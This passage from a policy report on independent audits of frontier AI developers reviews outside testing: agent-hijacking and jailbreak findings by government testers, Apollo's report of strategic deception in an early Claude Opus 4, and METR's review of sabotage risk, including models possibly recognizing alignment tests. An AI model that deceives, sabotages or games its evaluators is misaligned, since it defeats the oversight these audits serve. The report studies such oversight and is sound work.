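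Pooled funding would be cheap. At $1 million per audit, six developers would pay a total of $6 million a year. But the fee has to cover the work, as the reformed fee in Gujarat did and the market price did not. If a regulator paid $300,000 for an audit that costs $1 million to do properly, auditors would have a strong reason to skip tests, however independent they were. Who runs the pool also matters, because developers who controlled it could cut a strict auditor's budget. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to client payment by the end of 2026. Developers still hire the auditors under both the Illinois law and the House bill.

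Re-checks may be the most practical remedy, because they don't require changing who hires the auditor. Since there are few developers, a second team could repeat a fifth of the checks in every audit, without auditors knowing in advance which fifth. The developer would have to preserve its logs and a copy of the tested model. Calder had changed its filters within months, and re-checking the new ones would not show whether the old audit was accurate. To repeat attacks on the model, the second team would also have to compete with auditors for the same scarce specialists.

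Johnson and colleagues estimate that federal workplace inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where they were likely to prevent the most. A re-checking team could similarly concentrate on the tests where a false report would be most dangerous, such as those for biological weapons, and pick a few others at random so that auditors couldn't safely skip any part of the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modeled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could run the re-checks.

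Cooling-off periods address the prospect of a job at the audited company, which the other remedies don't. Suppose Calder would pay the lead auditor $500,000 a year more than the audit firm does. If a gentle report raises the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points, and the auditor would expect to stay at Calder for four years, the report is worth an expected $200,000 to the auditor. The audit firm would bear most of the penalty for a false report, so the penalty may not deter the individual. Barring auditors from joining a company for two years after auditing it would delay this reward and reduce its value.

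None of the studies above isolates the effect of a cooling-off period, and the rule would reduce the number of available auditors in a field that has few experts. Brundage and colleagues want restrictions on moves in both directions, but would let recent employees of a developer do narrow technical tasks in an audit that someone else leads. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit. That could exclude former employees for years, because many AI companies are private and their shares are hard to sell quickly. If regulators can restrict only one direction, restricting moves from auditor to developer is better. It removes the hope of a job offer while keeping trained auditors available, whereas a ban on recent developer staff excludes some of the people who know best where to look for problems.

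## Whether outside scrutiny has made AI systems safer

The studies of factories, workplaces and town budgets measured what changed after outsiders inspected or audited them. Most of the evidence about AI shows only that an outsider reported a flaw and the developer announced a fix. An outside test can find a flaw, get it fixed, change a developer's decision, or reduce harm, and each of these is harder to show than the one before. Evidence of a fix is stronger if someone other than the developer retested the system. A changed decision is evidence that the test had an effect only if the developer wouldn't have made the same decision anyway.

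No study has estimated the effect of mandatory audits on frontier developers, because the first such audits, in Illinois, do not begin until January 2028. Brundage and colleagues predict that auditing "would improve safety and security outcomes". The direct evidence comes from voluntary tests of frontier models and audits of other kinds of AI.

### What government testers found

In July 2025 CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff at first thought OpenAI's defenses made the flaws useless, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents,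 the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

This is good evidence that outsiders can find things a developer's staff miss, and that a developer will act on them quickly. But the product was already on sale, so the finding couldn't affect its release. OpenAI also doesn't report that CAISI repeated the attack after the fix.

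From May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August, the UK AI Security Institute worked with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy documents, and the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off account bans so that the testers could keep attacking. The two teams met about once a week. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its filters.

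This case comes closest to a before-and-after measurement because the institute attacked again after each round of changes. Late in the process, beating the whole system took sophisticated techniques, and developing an attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. But other testers also spent more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the institute. OpenAI does not mention any delay to either release.

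OpenAI reports that the AI Security Institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end of their collaboration. The institute confirmed the collaboration on its own website but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. CyberScoop also relied on those posts. OpenAI and the institute agree, but most of the published detail comes from OpenAI, which was selling the product.

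The institute's later attack on GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence of a fix, because the institute could not verify OpenAI's repair. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it reproduced each reported jailbreak, mitigated it and tested again. This is the right procedure, but the company was checking its own repairs.

Outside testing also carries risks. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed two testing incidents, one at Irregular, a private testing firm, and the other at the institute, where security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, the institute's staff stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

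### Apollo's advice against deployment

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against deploying it internally or externally. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version.

Anthropic's account of this episode in the system card does not establish that an outsider stopped a release. Anthropic's staff had already seen largely the same behavior. They traced most of it to the early version's tendency to obey harmful instructions, which they later reduced. That version was a snapshot from partway through development, so Anthropic might never have released it anyway. Apollo's scenarios were also severe, since most told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost".

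Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It ran similar scenarios itself and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. If Apollo had repeated its tests, the results would have shown whether the fix worked under the conditions that had caused the alarm.

### Reviews of a developer's evidence

According to METR (2025), when it reviewed the experiments in which OpenAI made a dangerous version of gpt-oss, OpenAI considered only recommendations that aimed to improve testing, mattered for catastrophic risk and could be carried out in 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, perhaps because METR left out one that OpenAI had only partly addressed.

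METR had marked as urgent its recommendation that OpenAI set clear criteria for deciding when a model had reached the "High" level of danger, which triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI replied that it judged the evidence as a whole. It later said it had registered thresholds internally in advance for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share them. It did adopt METR's other five urgent recommendations, which improved the experiments. The outsiders could therefore influence how OpenAI measured danger more easily than where it set the thresholds, and nobody had asked METR whether OpenAI should release the model.

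In 2026 METR had more access when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and a draft of an internal critique, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehavior was "very low but not negligible", but it makes two major objections to the argument, that the model might have recognized Anthropic's alignment tests and that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own. METR was uncertain about a central claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from such an assessment.

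The private answers gave METR facts that the public report left out, and these changed some of its judgments. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for ones that might reward seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 percent of them and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand, which removed much of METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on covert sabotage. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's score, which was probably too high, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in other experiments.

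None of this could influence the launch, because the model had been on sale for weeks. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use without major incidents. It is reasonable to use that evidence when reviewing a released model, but an evaluator working before release wouldn't have it.

METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research came later still, in May. METR criticized the employee survey and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. METR expected Anthropic to revise its report in response. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had announced the more capable Claude Mythos in April, so the review did not apply to the company's best model by the time METR published it.

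| Test or review | What outsiders found | What the developer did | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Two vulnerabilities | Fixed them in one business day | None; already released |
| UK AI Security Institute, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (May to August 2025) | Flaws in more than a dozen reports | Strengthened safeguards, which the institute attacked again | None reported |
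| Apollo, early Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Frequent strategic deception | Reduced the main cause, by its own tests | Unclear; released a later version |
| METR, gpt-oss experiments (2025) | Gaps in the methods | Adopted eight or nine of 17 recommendations | None reported |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 risk report (March 2026) | Weak steps in the argument | Revised the report | None; already released |
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | A universal jailbreak | Updated safeguards, which the institute couldn't verify | None reported |

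None of these cases includes a measurement of harm. Fixing a vulnerability that lets attackers impersonate users has very probably protected someone, but no one has counted the attacks it prevented.

OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in the fall of 2026. In September OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). In November Anthropic announced a pause of at least six weeks. Amodei said the filters against misuse did not yet meet the company's own standard for more capable models. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has also embedded METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture with "employee-like access". Any of them could have influenced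 the decision, but Amodei does not credit them. For now, both delays are better evidence for self-assessment than for outside scrutiny.

### Face analysis and the value of publicity

An older case has clearer measurements. In 2018 the Gender Shades study tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and published the companies' error rates for men and women with lighter and darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the systems on the same photographs. All three companies named in the first audit, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

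Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4 percent and Kairos's was 22.5 percent. This suggests that the publicity pushed the three companies in the first audit to improve, but it doesn't quite prove it, because the study has no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos. They could have been improving too, from a worse start.

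The three companies may also have tuned their systems to a test they knew about. Even a real gain in accuracy may not leave people better off, since police or employers can misuse an accurate system.

This is still better evidence of a fix than most of what exists for frontier models, because the same outsiders repeated the same test and published both results. Raji and Buolamwini didn't need the companies' permission, but an evaluator who needs unreleased models and confidential files has to accept the developer's terms.

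### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum.

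For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the audit reports and job applicant notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. It covers a hiring tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have concluded that its tool isn't covered, or might be hiding a bad result. An outsider can't tell which, so the study couldn't determine how many employers violated the law.

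Employers had a financial reason to stay silent. The study puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while an audit that revealed discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit. The same incentive may explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

The audits were often incomplete. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of them for *Auditing the Audits* and found missing demographic data, unclear ways of combining results, and measures that did not match how employers used the tools. Missing data can reverse a result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 41 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.82. Another 20 applicants, none of whom advanced, didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's rate is 41 out of 120, or 34 percent, and the ratio falls to 0.68.

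New York City officials caught little of this. The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and published the results that December. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer protection department had examined 32 posted audits and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75 percent of the comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the recommended changes.

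*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Some employers and auditors have posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erases the earlier result and makes later research even harder.

The comparison with frontier AI is only partly fair. A frontier developer will find it harder to go unnoticed than a New York City employer, because a state can list the few companies that train frontier models, while the city has many thousands of employers. But the developer still decides which promises to put in its framework, much as employers decide which tools the city law covers.

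### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Many of these services use AI to recommend and remove content. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must later publish both the audit report and its response. Most of the first reports came out in late 2024.

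The Act therefore creates a public record of findings and promised fixes, which frontier testing lacks. Researchers could use each year's audit to check whether a company acted on the previous year's recommendations. But the auditors judge whether platforms meet their legal duties, such as assessing risks to children, and don't measure how many children are harmed.

Enforcement is not good evidence of the audits' effect either. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million for breaches that included misleading users with its paid verification badges. But it had opened its own investigation two years earlier, before the first audits were finished.

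### What Facebook's assessors missed

A company can pass an audit despite a serious failure. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized a settlement with Facebook over charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to examine its privacy program every two years. PricewaterhouseCoopers reviewed the period from February 2015 to February 2017 and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance.

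During that period, in December 2015, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained user data that a researcher had collected through a personality quiz. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Journalists and a whistleblower revealed the extent of it to the public in March 2018.

The FTC responded by changing what evidence Facebook's assessor may rely on. Under a 2019 settlement, which included a $5 billion penalty, the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers assert. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program.

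One company before and after a scandal is a small sample, and the program had changed in the meantime. Still, the contrast is consistent with the warning by Brundage and colleagues that an auditor with limited access can miss differences between what a company documents and what it does.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Comparing developers that use outside evaluators with those that don't would give the wrong answer about whether outside testing improves safety. Suppose careful developers each have two serious incidents a year and careless ones have eight, whether or not an outsider tests their models. If only the careful developers invite evaluators, each tested company will have six fewer incidents a year than each untested one, and testing will look effective although it did nothing. If developers instead call in outsiders mainly for their most dangerous models, testing will appear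 to cause incidents.

Governments can also affect which models get tested. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had examined them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that the new Anthropic model was the second in a month that the company had not submitted. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but did not. Zvi Mowshowitz would have asked for one (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

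Much of the testing also never becomes public. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat an assessor's own work as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval to publish it. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. METR says the review of its gpt-oss post led it to remove one reference to an unpublished draft but didn't change its conclusions. The federal government disclosed even less about its own reviews, and the rules for them were still secret in September.

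Selective publication can make outside testing look more effective than it is. Suppose outsiders run 20 evaluations and 5 lead to a real fix. If developers publish all 5 but only 5 of the other 15, readers will see a success rate of 50 percent when the true rate is 25 percent. Selective publication can also make testing look less effective, if developers don't disclose the most embarrassing flaws that outsiders helped them fix.

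Developers also change many things at once. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, alongside work by human experts and outside testers. If attacks on the model became rarer, the cause could be the automated search, the outside testers, or a change in training.

Catastrophes are too rare to count, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose there are six developers, three audited and three not. An unaudited developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and an audit halves that. If audits had no effect, half of all catastrophes would come from the unaudited group. If they do halve the risk, two-thirds would. Telling these apart with conventional statistical confidence (a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect) takes about 68 catastrophes.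 The six developers would together cause

3 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.045

catastrophes a year, so the study would take about 1,500 years. Researchers therefore have to measure something more common, such as broken safety promises or the effort needed to get past a filter.

### A study that could measure it

The most direct test of whether mandatory audits improve safety would start them at different times for different developers, in random order. Of six developers, two could start in January, two in July and two the following January. Every six months, a separate team would measure the safety of all six developers' systems in the same way, without knowing which developers had been audited. Those still waiting for audits would serve as the comparison group.

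Suppose the team checks promises in the developers' safety frameworks. At the developers that have started, the share of broken promises falls from 30 to 18 percent, while at those still waiting it falls from 30 to 25 percent, perhaps because methods are improving everywhere. The estimated effect of the audits is

(18 − 30) − (25 − 30) = −7 percentage points.

This is the comparison that the study of face analysis could not make, for lack of earlier figures on Amazon and Kairos.

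With so few developers, chance is a serious problem. There are only 20 ways to split six companies into an audited group and an unaudited group of three each, so even the strongest possible result would occur by luck 1 time in 20. Auditing the companies in three waves of two allows 6!/(2! × 2! × 2!) = 90 orders, which lowers that chance to about 1 in 90. Using more waves is therefore an easy way to make the study more informative.

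Randomizing within companies would give researchers many more cases. If each of the six frameworks contains 30 checkable promises, a regulator could choose 15 from each at random for a thorough audit, making 90 audited and 90 unaudited promises. Suppose the measuring team later finds that the developers have broken 15 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. The standard error of the difference is

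√(0.15 × 0.85/90 + 0.30 × 0.70/90) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 percentage points. A gap of 15 points is about 2.4 times that, so luck would be an unlikely explanation. The evidence would be weaker if a company tends to keep or break its promises together, for the same reason that 100 wordings of one attack don't count as 100 independent trials.

A company might also respond to an audit of some promises by handling all of them better, and comparing the audited promises with the rest would then understate the benefit. If the company knew in advance which promises the auditor had picked, it could move staff to them from the others, and the comparison would overstate the benefit. It would help to compare developers with one another as well, because that comparison would show a benefit that spreads across a whole company.

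The choice of measurements matters as much as the lottery. The team could record how many hours hired specialists need to get past a filter, whether staff tested the right version of a model, and how many serious incidents appear in a random sample of logs, rather than in developers' own reports. It should commit to its measurements in advance and publish the results whatever they are, with dangerous details removed. The study could then show whether audits make developers keep more promises and build stronger safeguards, but readers would still have to infer whether that prevents catastrophes.

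Illinois has not planned for such a study. All developers covered by its law must begin audits in January 2028, which will leave no unaudited developers in the state's program for comparison. Researchers could still measure the developers in 2027 to get figures from before the audits. The state could also keep the common start date and randomly assign an extra check on top of the required audits. For example, an outside team could attack some developers' safeguards in the first year and the others' in the second.
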